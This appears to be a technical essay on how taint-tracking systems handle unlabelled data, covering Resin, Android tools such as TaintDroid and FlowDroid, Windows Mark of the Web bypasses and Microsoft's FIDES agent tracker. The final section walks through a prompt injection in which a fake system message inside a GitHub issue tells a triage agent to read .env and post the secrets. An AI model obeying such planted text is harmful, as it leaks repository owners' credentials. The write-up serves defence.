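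One fix is to save the label with the value. *Improving Application Security with Data Flow Assertions* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes Resin, a modified version of the software that runs PHP and Python programs, which does this. Resin's labels are objects called policies, which can contain code as well as a mark such as "untrusted". When a PHP application creates a database table, Resin adds a policy column for each data column. It rewrites queries to store and fetch each value's policy along with the value, and reattaches the policy when the value is fetched. For files, it keeps the policies in extended attributes, which the file system stores with the file.

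In the PIN attack, the name would come back from the database marked as untrusted, and the syntax check would block the `UPDATE`. A label that records sanitization needs more care. Resin also lets programmers mark text as "sanitized for SQL" after doubling its quotation marks, but the database removes the doubling when it stores the text. If that mark came back with the text, it would be false, and a check that relied on it would let the attack through.

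The extra columns make database operations much slower. In Yip and colleagues' tests, reading ten labelled cells took 832 microseconds instead of 134, and inserting ten took 508 instead of 65. Most of the extra time remained even when the data had no policies, because Resin still had to parse and rewrite each query. The slowdown for a whole page was smaller, with HotCRP taking 88 milliseconds to produce a page instead of 66, or 33% more. The PHP version of Resin has almost 6,000 lines of code, of which about 2,600 parse and translate SQL.

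Application programmers had less to do, since a 22-line rule in the forum software phpBB stopped four known XSS vulnerabilities. In one of them, phpBB fetched a domain's ownership record from a whois server and put the reply straight into a page, so an attacker could write a script into the record. The rule caught the script because it treated all external input as untrusted, including replies from servers that phpBB itself had contacted.

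Resin can still receive unlabelled data. A program that doesn't run on Resin may write to the same database, and Resin doesn't track what happens inside the database, so a stored procedure that copies text between columns could copy it without its policy. Yip and colleagues state that the default filter "always permits data that has no policy", so Resin fails open on such data. Persistent labels therefore close the gap only for data that Resin itself has written.

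Programmers can replace that filter with a stricter one. To stop attackers from uploading PHP files and running them, Yip and colleagues attached an approval policy to every legitimate code file at installation and made the interpreter reject code without it. This 12-line rule stopped known attacks on five applications. However, somebody has to approve every new file, and a plug-in won't run if they forget to approve it.

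### Treating every read as untrusted

The other repair is for the tracker to mark everything it reads from storage as untrusted or, with positive tainting, to give it no trusted mark. This needs no extra columns, and it also covers old records and data written by other programs.

A check on the text's role at the sink avoids many of the false alarms in the blog example, because an encoded title contains no script for the check to block. Legitimate features break when an application stores code on purpose. Bugzilla's stored query fragments are one case, and the sites that Steffens and colleagues found vulnerable provide many more:

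| What the site meant to store | Domains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 214 | encode it before adding it to the page |
| Structured data that the site read by running it as JavaScript | 108 | use a proper parser (27 domains would need a new format or a custom parser) |
| JavaScript | 90 | move the stored code out of the page's reach |
| HTML without scripts | 11 | remove any scripts |
| HTML with scripts | 5 | remove the feature |
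| Name of a server to load files from | 28 | check it against a list of allowed servers |

Some domains appear in more than one row. Treating stored plain text as untrusted does little harm, since it was only meant to be displayed. But up to 95 of the 418 domains, or 23%, stored scripts that were meant to run, often to save loading time. On these sites, a browser that refused to run anything from storage would block the developer's script along with the attacker's. For this reason, Steffens and colleagues concluded that an earlier browser defence, which stopped tainted text from the web address from running as code, could not simply be extended to storage.

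Saving a label beside the script would not solve the problem either, because an attacker who can overwrite local storage can overwrite the label too. For cached scripts, the researchers recommended service workers, which are background programs that fetch and store a site's files separately from its pages. Neither of the two attackers they considered could tamper with the worker's code, and the worker could refresh its copy of the script from the server after each use. The site could still load quickly without trusting the contents of local storage, although not every browser supported service workers in 2018.

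## Android taint analysis: unlisted sources, native code and library calls without a model

Unlike the web trackers in the previous sections, which look for hostile text, most Android tools look for leaks of private data, so their labels record confidentiality. The tracker marks a value as "location" or "phone number" when it comes from a source of private data, and the sinks are functions that send data off the phone or put it where other apps can read it. Data without a label counts as public, which is the fail-open default applied to confidentiality. Like negative tainting, this default needs a complete list of what to mark.

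### How TaintDroid follows private data

TaintDroid is a modified version of Android that tracks private data while apps run. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) built it because Android's permissions control whether an app may read the user's location, but not where the app then sends it. TaintDroid logs each transmission of labelled data, along with the app responsible and the destination, but doesn't block anything.

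When a weather app asks for the user's position, Android's location manager, which TaintDroid trusts, gets the coordinates and marks them "location". TaintDroid adds similar marks to data from the accelerometer, microphone, camera, address book and text messages, and to the phone number and the serial numbers of the phone and SIM card. It stores the marks as 32 bits beside each variable, one bit for each kind of private data.

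The location manager passes the coordinates to the app in a message. TaintDroid gives the whole message one tag, the union of all the marks inside it, and copies that tag to everything the app reads from the message. Within the app, a modified interpreter updates the tags at each instruction. If $\tau(x)$ is the tag of $x$ and the app computes $a$ from $b$ and $c$, then

$$\tau(a) = \tau(b) \cup \tau(c).$$

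A constant has the empty tag, so joining the text `lat=` to the latitude gives text with the tag $\varnothing \cup \{\text{location}\} = \{\text{location}\}$. If the app saves this text, TaintDroid stores one tag for the whole file in its extended attributes, as Resin does. Memory cards normally used a format without such attributes, so the researchers had to support another format. When the app sends the text to a server, a check in Android's network library finds the tag and logs the transmission.

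A value from a source that nobody listed also starts with the empty tag, so the check treats it like a constant.

TaintDroid's interpreter can't follow native code, which is written in languages such as C and runs directly on the processor. For Android's own native libraries, TaintDroid lets each function run and sets the marks when it returns. The researchers inspected the 186 functions built into the interpreter in Android 2.3.4 by hand and needed to patch only five. For the much larger group of other native functions, they wrote some rules by hand and otherwise gave the return value all the marks of the arguments. This default works for a cosine function, but it can lose a mark when a function writes its result into an object instead of returning it.

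TaintDroid does not load native libraries that come with an app, because they could do anything, including tamper with the tags. This strict fail-closed choice affected no more than about 5% of popular free apps in 2010.

### What TaintDroid found in 30 apps

Enck and colleagues started with 1,100 popular free apps. They kept the 358 that could use the internet and at least one of the location, camera and microphone, and picked 30 of these at random. They then used each app by hand and compared TaintDroid's log with a recording of the network traffic.

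TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions. The researchers judged 37 to be clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings, and the other 68, from 20 of the apps, to be potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers. Seven collected the phone's serial number without saying so in a licence agreement. One app sent the phone number and SIM details every time the phone started, even before the user had first opened the app.

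A longer account, *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014), adds a second study from 2012. Of the 30 apps, 20 still existed, and two of those failed to run because they now depended on their own native libraries. The fraction of tested apps that misused private data was similar to that in the first study. The researchers had added and improved sources since 2010, which exposed two more potential violations. One app sent an advertising company a list of everything installed on the phone, and another sent address-book entries to outside servers, apparently by accident.

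Tracking slowed a test of pure computation by 14% in 2010. The slowdown rose to 32% on a later Android version that compiled frequently used code, because compilation sped up the app's ordinary work more than it sped up the tracking. Users would hardly have noticed, since opening an app took 91 milliseconds with tracking and 79 without.

Every flag TaintDroid raised in the 2010 study was correct, not counting one source that the researchers had switched off. They couldn't measure how much TaintDroid missed, because they used the traffic recordings only to check what it had flagged.

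Enck and colleagues switched off the IMSI, a number that identifies a mobile subscriber, as a source. Its first digits give the country and network, and Android uses them as settings in many internal messages. Because each message had only one tag, everything sent with those digits was tagged as private, and the tag spread too widely to be useful. Switching off the source stopped this label creep but left a coverage gap, because an app that sent only the IMSI would have gone unnoticed. They still caught two apps sending it, but only because the same transmissions contained a phone number and a SIM serial number, which were both tagged. The researchers later built a version that tags individual bytes in a message. This avoids the problem but makes messages 50% to 475% slower than on ordinary Android, compared with 35% to 230% for one tag per message.

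### Private data from unlisted sources

In *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks*, Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden (2014) tested how complete TaintDroid's sources were. They took the methods (functions) that occurred most often in about 11,000 malicious apps. For each method, they wrote a small app that read the data and sent it over the network, then ran the app on a phone with TaintDroid. They also looked up the same methods in the published lists of SCanDroid and DeD, two tools that analyse apps without running them.

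| Data | Methods | TaintDroid | SCanDroid | DeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude and latitude | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Phone number; device, subscriber and SIM numbers | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Browser bookmarks | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Numbers of the nearest phone mast and its area | 2 | no | no | no |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware addresses | 2 | no | no | no |
| Name of the Wi-Fi network | 1 | no | no | no |
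| List of the user's accounts | 1 | no | no | no |
| Country setting and time zone | 2 | no | no | no |
| Recognized, out of 15 | | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The country setting and time zone are not very private, so some of these omissions may have been deliberate. The phone mast is a more serious omission, because an app that would be flagged for reading the GPS position can read the mast's number instead and learn roughly where the user is. Rasthofer and colleagues examined some of the malicious apps and confirmed that data from unlisted sources reached the attackers' servers.

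The same data can also have several sources. Paderborn University's project page *SuSi* notes that several methods in different parts of Android, including one in the preinstalled email app, return the phone's serial number. The malicious apps in the collection didn't use these hidden sources, perhaps because the ordinary ones still worked well enough.

Enck and colleagues describe two further ways around TaintDroid that are unrelated to its list. A malicious app can leak data through implicit flows, which TaintDroid doesn't track. It can also send data to a server in one form and then get it back, and TaintDroid doesn't recognize the data when it returns.

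### FlowDroid and the search for a complete list

TaintDroid tracks only what an app does while someone is using it, and some malware avoids malicious actions when it detects a monitor. *FlowDroid* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2014) introduced a tool that analyzes an app's code without running it. The tool starts at each call to a listed source, follows the value through assignments and method calls, and reports a leak if the value reaches a listed sink.

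An Android app has no single starting point. The system calls different parts of it when the user opens a screen, presses a button or moves to a new place. FlowDroid therefore generates an artificial main method that calls all these parts in every order the system might. In one example, an app reads a password when a screen restarts and sends it by text message when the user presses a button. A tool would miss this leak if its model of the app didn't allow the button press to follow the restart.

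A taint analysis tool doesn't track values from sources missing from its list, however well it tracks others. Android 4.2 had about 110,000 public methods, too many to classify by hand, and each new version adds more. Some earlier tools chose their sources from the methods that require a permission. But an app can read the name of the phone's network operator without a permission, and Rasthofer and colleagues found malware that sent this name to a server.

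Their solution was SuSi, a program that learns to recognize sources and sinks from examples. They labelled 779 methods by hand as source, sink or neither. SuSi describes each method by 144 features, such as whether its name begins with "get", what type of value it returns and whether data from a reading operation inside it flows into the result. A support vector machine, a standard algorithm for learning a boundary between classes, then classifies the remaining methods. Names and types alone gave at most about 60% accuracy, and the data-flow features produced most of the improvement beyond that.

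The researchers measured accuracy ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the examples and testing on the rest. The figures below are for the version without permission data, the one they could use on all of Android. Recall is the share of a class's true members that SuSi found, and precision is the share of the members SuSi assigned to that class that belonged there.

| Class | Share of examples | Recall | Precision |
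|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 13% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Sink | 22% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Neither | 65% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Weighted average | | 92.8% | 92.8% |

SuSi missed about one source in ten and one sink in seven, and these misses matter most here. The average result looks better because two thirds of the examples are neither sources nor sinks. All the examples came from a set of 12,600 methods with known permissions, so accuracy on the other 97,000 or so could differ. A manual check of two newer Google interfaces was encouraging, with recall of at least 97% for sources and 88% for sinks.

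SuSi found hundreds of sources and sinks in Android 4.2, including every one on the lists available for comparison. The malicious apps in the study used more than 900 of these sources and 500 of these sinks, while DeD's list had about 100 sources and 35 sinks. FlowDroid adopted SuSi's list.

SuSi's definition of a source covers only methods that return a value, so it leaves out data that Android delivers by calling a method in the app and passing the value to it. An app can register for raw GPS messages this way and extract the coordinates itself. Password fields are also difficult because the same Android method returns a password field or an ordinary button, depending on the number the app gives it. FlowDroid handles many such cases separately by reading the app's layout files and looking for methods that the system may call.

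### A library call without a model

Even a value from a listed source can lose its label at a call to outside code. A model of a library function states which inputs affect which outputs. In this invented example, the tool has no model for either function in `lib`:

```java
String id = phone.getDeviceId();   // listed source
String a  = lib.encode(id);        // returns the ID in another form
String b  = lib.greeting(id);      // ignores the ID, returns "hello"
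net.send(a);                       // leak
net.send(b);                       // harmless
```

The tool can either let the label stop at the call or put it on every output.

| Rule for the two calls | Label of `a` | Label of `b` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label stops | none | none | misses the leak |
| Every output gets the label | private | private | reports the leak and one false alarm |
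| Correct models for both | private | none | reports only the leak |

The first rule fails open and the second fails closed. The choice is similar for an AI agent that calls a tool without annotations.

As a third option, FlowDroid can analyse the library's code along with the app's if the library is written in Java. Doing this everywhere takes a lot of time and memory and can introduce new errors. Arzt and colleagues therefore wrote short rules for common operations. One rule, for example, marks a whole set as private when a private item is added to it. FlowDroid analyses the library's code only where it has no rule.

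FlowDroid can't do the same with native code. If a native function has no rule and any of its arguments has a label, FlowDroid labels all the arguments and the return value. Arzt and colleagues call this a "sensible default" but admit that it can add labels where they don't belong and miss labels where they do.

This rule fails closed only for data that already had a label when it entered the function. If native code reads the phone's serial number itself, the function receives no labelled argument, so its output has no label. A cautious propagation rule therefore doesn't make up for an incomplete list of sources.

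### How the tools performed in 2018

On DroidBench, a set of 39 small test apps written by the team that built FlowDroid, FlowDroid found 93% of the leaks, and 86% of its reports were correct. In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) checked such figures for six tools, using 235 small test cases and 30 real apps. The check wasn't fully independent, since Bodden had worked on both FlowDroid and SuSi.

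Earlier evaluations had often only counted leaks, so a tool could report the wrong leak and still get the right total. At least one DroidBench app was even listed as having a leak when it had none. Pauck and colleagues specified the exact source and sink for each case, then built a program that ran every tool on the same cases and compared its answers with the expected ones. They scored accuracy with the F-measure, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

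$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

FlowDroid's original figures correspond to an F-measure of about 0.89. On the larger and harder DroidBench 3.0, FlowDroid and three of the other tools scored about 0.6. Part of the drop comes from new cases designed to defeat existing tools. But FlowDroid also scored 9% below its published result on older versions of the benchmark, and the others scored roughly 19% to 25% below theirs. FlowDroid matched its published score on one smaller subset.

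The results for separate categories show where the tools failed:

| Type of test case | FlowDroid | Amandroid | Average of six tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling apart fields and objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Methods that the system calls | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Starting, pausing and restarting | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Data passed between apps | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Reflection (calling a method by a name given as text) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
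| Code loaded while the app runs | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Native code | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Implicit flows | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pauck and colleagues made sure every tool recognized the sources and sinks in these small tests, so incomplete lists can't explain the low scores. The tools' developers hadn't promised to handle the last four categories, apart from some special cases. FlowDroid scored zero on native code despite its cautious rule, which doesn't help when native code itself reads the private data or sends it out.

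The 30 real apps are weaker evidence. They contained 841,514 possible source-sink pairs, too many to check by hand, so the researchers examined only the 26 flows that at least two tools had reported. They confirmed 22 of these as leaks. FlowDroid found all 22 and Amandroid found one. The test excluded any leak reported by fewer than two tools, so FlowDroid may have missed others in these apps.

FlowDroid also finished only 18 of the 30 apps within the half-hour limit, and several other tools crashed on apps built for newer Android versions. If a tool doesn't finish analysing an app, it reports no warnings. An app store that treated the lack of warnings as approval would be failing open, regardless of how the tool handled unlabelled data.

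### Leaks planted in real code

A benchmark finds only the weaknesses its designers thought of. In *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation*, Bonett, Kafle and colleagues (2018) looked for unknown weaknesses by planting leaks in existing apps, such as code that reads calendar data and writes it to the phone's log. Their program, μSE, inserts leaks wherever they could go in an app, then runs the app and discards the leaks that never execute. The tool under test then analyses the app with the remaining leaks. If it misses one, the researchers work out why and confirm the flaw with a separate test.

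Tests of seven tools revealed 13 undocumented flaws in FlowDroid. All 13 also affected the tools built on FlowDroid's code, while tools that borrowed only its ideas had slightly fewer than half of them.

FlowDroid 1.5 didn't analyse leaks inside fragments, which are reusable sections of a screen, even though more than 90% of popular apps contained them. At least 13 research tools extended that version, and none of their papers mentioned the problem. Bonett and colleagues wrote patches that worked on version 2.0, and FlowDroid's developers accepted them, but version 2.5 still missed the leaks.

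Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *μSE*, report a total of 25 undocumented flaws across several tools. An extended version of the original study, *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021), warns that some classes of flaw come from a tool's basic design and may need substantial research to fix. That total doesn't show how many real leaks the tools miss, since a flaw may affect anywhere from almost no apps to nearly all of them.

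### Code missing from the call graph

The fragment flaw is an example of a wider problem. A static tool first builds a call graph, a map of which methods can call which others, and then examines only the methods it can reach on that map. If a method is missing from the map, the tool detects neither the private data the method reads nor the data it sends.

Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, analysed 1,000 apps with 13 static tools, then ran the same apps and recorded which methods executed. On average, a tool's call graph omitted 61% of the executed methods. The more precise graphs omitted more, and no existing approach reduced the omissions much.

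The missing methods had all run, so the tools weren't just leaving out dead code. But most methods never touch private data, so a missing method isn't necessarily a missed leak. Samhi and colleagues attribute many of the missing methods to apps built around outside frameworks, where the calls to the app's methods come from the framework and don't appear in the app's own code. Tools also miss calls they can't resolve. FlowDroid, for instance, follows a reflective call only if the method's name appears in the code as a fixed string.

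Leaving out an unresolved call is like a fail-open default applied to code instead of data. The cautious alternative is to assume the call could reach any matching method, but this adds many paths the app can never take, which lead to many false alarms.

### Which misses a stricter default would prevent

A tool that treated all unlabelled data as private, and only constants and listed public sources as public, would catch some of the leaks described above but not others.

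| Cause of the miss | Would the stricter default catch it? |
|---|---|
| Unlisted source, such as the phone mast's number | yes |
| Label lost at a library call without a model | yes |
| Native code that reads private data and returns it | yes |
| Private data read in code missing from the call graph | only if the tool can see the sink and the value arriving there |
| Sink in code missing from the call graph, or inside native code | no |
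| Implicit flow | no |
| Analysis that crashes or runs out of time | no |

Taint analysis misses implicit flows because the data that leaves the phone already has a label. If an app sends "1" when the user is in Berlin and "0" otherwise, the choice of value reveals whether the user is there, but the tool correctly marks both values as public because they are constants.

The stricter default would also be much harder to apply on Android than in WASP, where the trusted list was mostly the program's own strings. The list of public sources would have to cover most of 110,000 methods, and until it did, the tool would raise an alarm whenever an app sent out a screen size or a version number. Arzt and colleagues warn that false alarms can overwhelm security analysts until they stop using a tool.

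The version of TaintDroid that Rasthofer and colleagues tested marked everything from Android's main class for telephone information. This covered the phone number and the SIM card without a separate entry for each method, but it also marked an internal object number that revealed nothing about the user.

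## Windows downloads: files without a Mark of the Web are treated as local

When a browser on Windows saves a file from the internet, it attaches a label called the Mark of the Web. Like Perl's taint marks, the label records integrity. Windows treats a file without the label as local. Browsers, mail programs, archive programs and Windows itself all have to handle the mark correctly, and different companies write this software.

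### What the mark contains and which programs read it

The mark is a short text in a hidden stream called `Zone.Identifier`, which the NTFS file system stores alongside the file's contents. For an ordinary download it includes these lines:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

The number stands for a zone: 0 is the user's own computer, 1 the local intranet, 2 trusted sites, 3 the internet and 4 restricted sites. Eric Lawrence explains on the blog text/plain (2016) that Windows checks the zones of two addresses, the file's own and that of the page that linked to it, and records the less trusted zone. Windows therefore marks a file from a trusted site as coming from the internet if the link was on an ordinary web page.

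Several programs check or restrict files that carry the mark. Office opens a marked document in Protected View, a sandbox that blocks many kinds of malicious content. If the user double-clicks a marked program, a Windows service called SmartScreen looks up its reputation, and Windows checks its digital signature and asks the user to confirm. Starting the same program from a command line skips all of these steps.

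Users can endorse a file by ticking "Unblock" in its properties, which removes the mark. Windows 11 also deletes the mark from a program after SmartScreen has checked it.

### What a missing mark means

When a program looks up the zone of a file with no mark, Windows returns the local machine zone, as text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) shows with a PDF. This is a fail-open default. Windows also never writes a mark for the local machine zone (zone 0), so a file the user created looks the same as an unmarked download.

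Suppose a stranger's Word document reaches the disk in one of these ways:

| How the document arrives | Mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user saves it from a browser | yes | the browser writes the mark |
| Windows Explorer extracts it from a downloaded ZIP archive | usually | Explorer copies the archive's mark |
| The user drags it out of an email in Outlook 2010 | no | Outlook marked only attachments that the user opened or saved |
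| A script downloads it with the `curl` tool | no | `curl` doesn't write marks |
| The OneDrive sync program downloads it | no | the sync program doesn't write marks |
| The user copies it to a FAT32 memory stick | no | FAT32 can't store the stream |

In the Outlook, `curl` and OneDrive cases, nobody attaches a label. On the memory stick, the label existed and the copy lost it.

Windows can also treat a marked file as local because of timing. A downloader usually writes the file first and marks it afterwards. If a program checks the file's zone in between, Windows can cache "local" and keep returning it after the mark is added. Lawrence warns that this happens when the downloader writes the stream directly instead of using the Windows function that clears the cached result.

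### Blocking macros in marked files

Office documents can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks and that criminals use to install ransomware. Office had long disabled macros by default, but it showed an "Enable Content" button, and attackers only had to persuade people to click it. In 2022, Microsoft removed the button for marked files. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office now shows a banner only to notify the user that it has blocked the macros. To run them, the user must open the file's properties and tick "Unblock".

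The change started reaching preview users on 12 April 2022 and then the Current Channel, one of the regular release channels for Office. On 6 July, a user, Vince Hardwick, asked under Microsoft's announcement whether the company had undone it. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) quotes Microsoft's Angela Robertson, who replied that a rollback had begun and apologized that it had started before the notice. The notice is dated 7 July and mentions only "feedback". A post on AskWoody (2022) urged Microsoft to keep the block as the default and let administrators enable macros where needed.

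Microsoft then called the pause temporary and said it was making changes to "enhance usability", according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022). The block began to return to the Current Channel on 27 July. It reached the slower business channels between October 2022 and January 2023, but did not reach the planning program Project until August 2024.

ThreatDown remarked on how little Microsoft had explained, but Microsoft's guidance does show where the block could interrupt legitimate work. For example, Office blocks macros from a company's own file server if the user reaches the server by its IP address and nobody has listed that address as trusted. An Excel add-in with a Mark of the Web stays blocked even if a trusted publisher has signed it. Microsoft softened the change by still allowing macros in documents where the user had clicked "Enable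 Content" before the block.

### Disk images and archives that lost the mark

Once Office blocked macros in marked files, attackers had more reason to deliver files without the mark. One way was to put the document inside another file, because the browser marks the outer file and the program that opens it has to pass the mark on to the contents.

For years, Windows did not pass the mark from a disk image to the files inside it. Stevens (2017), in *ISO Files With Zone.Identifier*, demonstrated this with a marked image, `demo.iso`, that contained a Word document. Double-clicking the image made Windows 10 mount it as a drive. The document on that drive had no mark, and Word opened it outside Protected View. An ISO image exactly copies an optical disc, including its file system. According to the security company Red Canary, that file system cannot store the hidden stream that holds the mark.

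Microsoft fixed this in November 2022, more than five years after Stevens's demonstration. Files on a mounted image still have no marks of their own, but when a program looks up a file's zone, Windows now returns the zone of the image. In effect, the default for these unmarked files depends on where the image came from.

Windows Explorer did copy marks out of ZIP archives, but attackers found ways to stop it. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches MotW Zero-Day Exploited for Malware Delivery* describes three flaws that the researcher Will Dormann reported to Microsoft in the summer of 2022:

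- If the user ran a program directly from inside the archive, Windows showed no warning.
- If the attacker had made the file read-only, Explorer couldn't mark it. As Tripwire (2022) explains, Explorer wrote the file, made it read-only and only then tried to add the mark, which failed. The archive program 7-Zip added the mark before making the file read-only.
- If the program had a malformed digital signature, Windows skipped the warning even though the mark was there.

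The malformed-signature flaw differs from the other two because the label was present but the check failed open. Microsoft fixed the other two on 8 November 2022 and left this one for later.

SecurityWeek gives the read-only flaw the number CVE-2022-41091. Kolsek (2022), in *Free Micropatches For Bypassing "Mark of the Web" on Unzipped Files*, uses CVE-2022-41049 for what appears to be the same flaw. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2022-41091 Windows Mark of the Web Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, doesn't settle which number is correct, because it mentions neither ZIP archives nor read-only files. It gives a crafted `.url` file (an internet shortcut) as one possible means of attack and confirms that attackers had exploited the flaw. SecurityWeek links the read-only method to a campaign that spread Magniber ransomware, and reports that another researcher had found malicious samples at least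 ten months old by mid-October.

The advisory rates the flaw's severity at only 5.4 out of 10, presumably because losing the mark removes a precaution but runs no code by itself. Bill Demirkapi, a Microsoft engineer, said such bypasses "do not typically meet MSRC's bar for servicing", the standard Microsoft's security team uses to decide what to patch. Microsoft made an exception because attackers were using this one.

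7-Zip had a longer history of losing marks. In Lawrence's 2016 tests, version 15.14 marked a program if the user double-clicked it inside an archive, but not if the user extracted it first. Version 22.0 could copy the mark to every extracted file, but DShield's *7-Zip & MoW* notes that users had to turn this on.

After that, an attacker could still build a marked archive whose contents lost the mark when 7-Zip extracted them, according to Zero Day Initiative's *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Vulnerability* (2025). The fault came from archives nested inside other archives, according to 7-Zip's change log, which Openwall (2025) quotes. A researcher reported the flaw, CVE-2025-0411, on 1 October 2024, and version 24.09 fixed it, but only for people who install the new version.

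Microsoft is still fixing Mark of the Web bypasses in Windows. On 9 June 2026, it released updates for CVE-2026-45595, which an attacker could exploit by getting someone to download and open a crafted file. The advisory describes the harm in the same words as the 2022 advisory and gives the same score of 5.4, but lists no known attacks. It doesn't include an explanation of how the file avoided the mark.

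### A medium level for unlabelled objects

Windows has a second set of integrity labels, with a different default. Since Windows Vista, every running program has had an integrity level, which Windows compares with that of any file, registry key or other object the program tries to change. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes four main levels: low, medium, high and system. Most programs run at medium, and those with administrator rights run at high. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode ran the browser at low to limit the damage if a web page took control of it.

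A program $p$ may change an object $o$ only if

$$\text{level}(p) \ge \lambda^*(o),$$

and the ordinary file permissions must allow the change as well. Windows doesn't label most files when it creates them. An object without a label counts as medium, which makes sense when compared with the levels on either side:

| Default for unlabelled files | Can a low program change them? | Can a medium program change them? |
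|---|---|---|
| Low | yes | yes |
| **Medium (Windows)** | no | yes |
| High | no | no |

The medium default stops a hijacked browser from altering the user's documents, which a low default would allow. Word and other ordinary programs can still save those documents, which a high default would prevent, so most developers didn't have to change anything.

Microsoft also considered giving each file the level of the program that created it. But when User Account Control (which withholds administrator rights until the user agrees) is off, all of an administrator's programs run at the high level, so every document they saved would be labeled high. If someone later turned the feature on, the same person's programs would run at medium, and Windows would refuse them access to those documents. Files from older versions of Windows were also a problem, because they had no labels after an upgrade.

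Windows explicitly labels files created by low-integrity programs as low. Without that label, a temporary file created by the browser would count as medium, and the browser would then be unable to add to it.

The default protects unlabelled files from tampering by less trusted programs, but it does little to protect programs from a file's contents. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* states that a program may read data at any lower level and keeps its own level afterwards. If a medium program reads a low file and saves the text in a new one, the new file normally has no label and so counts as medium, even though no one has endorsed the text. A downloaded program whose file has no integrity label also starts at medium when an ordinary user opens it, and can then change that user's documents. Low programs can read most of the user's files if the ordinary permissions allow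 it, because Microsoft designed the levels mainly to prevent tampering, not leaks.

The alternative was to lower a program's level whenever it read something less trusted, much as the Copilot CLI tracker lowers the label of an agent's context. Microsoft decided against this because a program may already have important files open when its level drops. Closing those files could break the program, but leaving them open would let other programs at the lower level interfere with it and reach the files through it.

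### Why Windows can't distrust every unmarked file

If Windows treated unmarked files as downloads, Word would open the user's own letters in Protected View, and SmartScreen would check programs that had been on the computer for years. The medium default avoids this problem because it only affects whether a less trusted program may change a file. The Mark of the Web helps determine whether the file itself is dangerous, and a middle value would not work there because Word must either run the file's macros or block them.

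A fail-closed version would need a trusted mark on every safe file. Windows would have to mark everything already on the disk without knowing which files had come from strangers, and every program that creates files would have to mark them too. Memory sticks and archives would strip these marks as they do the present ones, and the user's own files would then be blocked. The 2022 pause suggests that people would object, since Microsoft backed down for several weeks over a narrower block that mostly affected files with an internet mark.

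Trusted marks would also need protection against forgery, because an attacker would have reason to mark a malicious file as safe. The internet mark is stored in a plain-text stream that any of the user's programs can write, but this matters little because an attacker gains nothing by adding that mark to a file.

A stricter default is more practical for code than for all files. Administrators can set Office to run only macros that a trusted publisher has digitally signed, which Microsoft recommends for people who need macros. Office then blocks unsigned macros whether or not the file has a mark. The signature is part of the document, so it stays with the file when it's extracted from a ZIP archive or copied from a memory stick, and an attacker can't forge it without the publisher's key. The organization has to first get the macros it needs signed. Once it trusts a publisher's certificate,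 Office runs every macro with a valid signature from that certificate.

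## Microsoft Agent Framework: two published defaults for a tool nobody labelled

Microsoft had to choose a default for missing labels again when it added taint tracking to Agent Framework, its library for building AI agents. The tracker is FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Cai and colleagues compared with NeuroTaint. It began as a research design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues, 2025). The code entered the library through pull request 5331, which Microsoft released in version 1.3.0 of the Python library on 7 May 2026, according to the release notes (*github microsoft/agent-framework python-1.3.0*, 2026). Microsoft announced the feature on 20 May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) and still calls it experimental.

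### The issue-triage agent

The announcement and the documentation use the same example, an agent that sorts the issues people open in a GitHub repository. It has four tools: `read_issue`, `read_file`, `write_file` and `post_comment`.

An attacker opens an issue that looks like an ordinary report of a failed build on macOS but ends with a fake system message. The message claims that the user has authorised access to the repository's secrets, and tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and post its contents as a comment.

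Each piece of content in FIDES can carry an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or `user_identity`). `user_identity` is the highest confidentiality level and is for credentials and personal details. Developers attach the labels inside the tools that fetch data. For example, `read_issue` labels each issue as untrusted, and as public or private depending on the repository. `read_file` labels what it returns as trusted and private.

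Middleware, which is code that runs before and after each tool call, combines the labels of the call's result with those of the context. It follows the usual rule of taking the less trusted integrity and the more restrictive confidentiality. This rule works only if the levels are ordered correctly. If a programmer ranked private below public by mistake, a secret would lose its protection as soon as it joined a public context.

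Before a call, the middleware compares the context's label with the requirements in the tool's declaration. `write_file` refuses an untrusted context, and `post_comment` refuses anything above public. If the hidden instruction fools the model, the run goes like this:

| Model's call | Context before the call | Result | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | trusted, public | runs | untrusted, public |
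| `read_file(".env")` | untrusted, public | runs | untrusted, private |
| `post_comment` with the secrets | untrusted, private | blocked: private is above public | unchanged |
| `write_file` | untrusted, private | blocked: context is untrusted | unchanged |

In Microsoft's example, the developer has chosen to turn blocks into approval requests, so the user sees which tool FIDES stopped and which label caused the block. A user who approves anyway can still publish the secrets.

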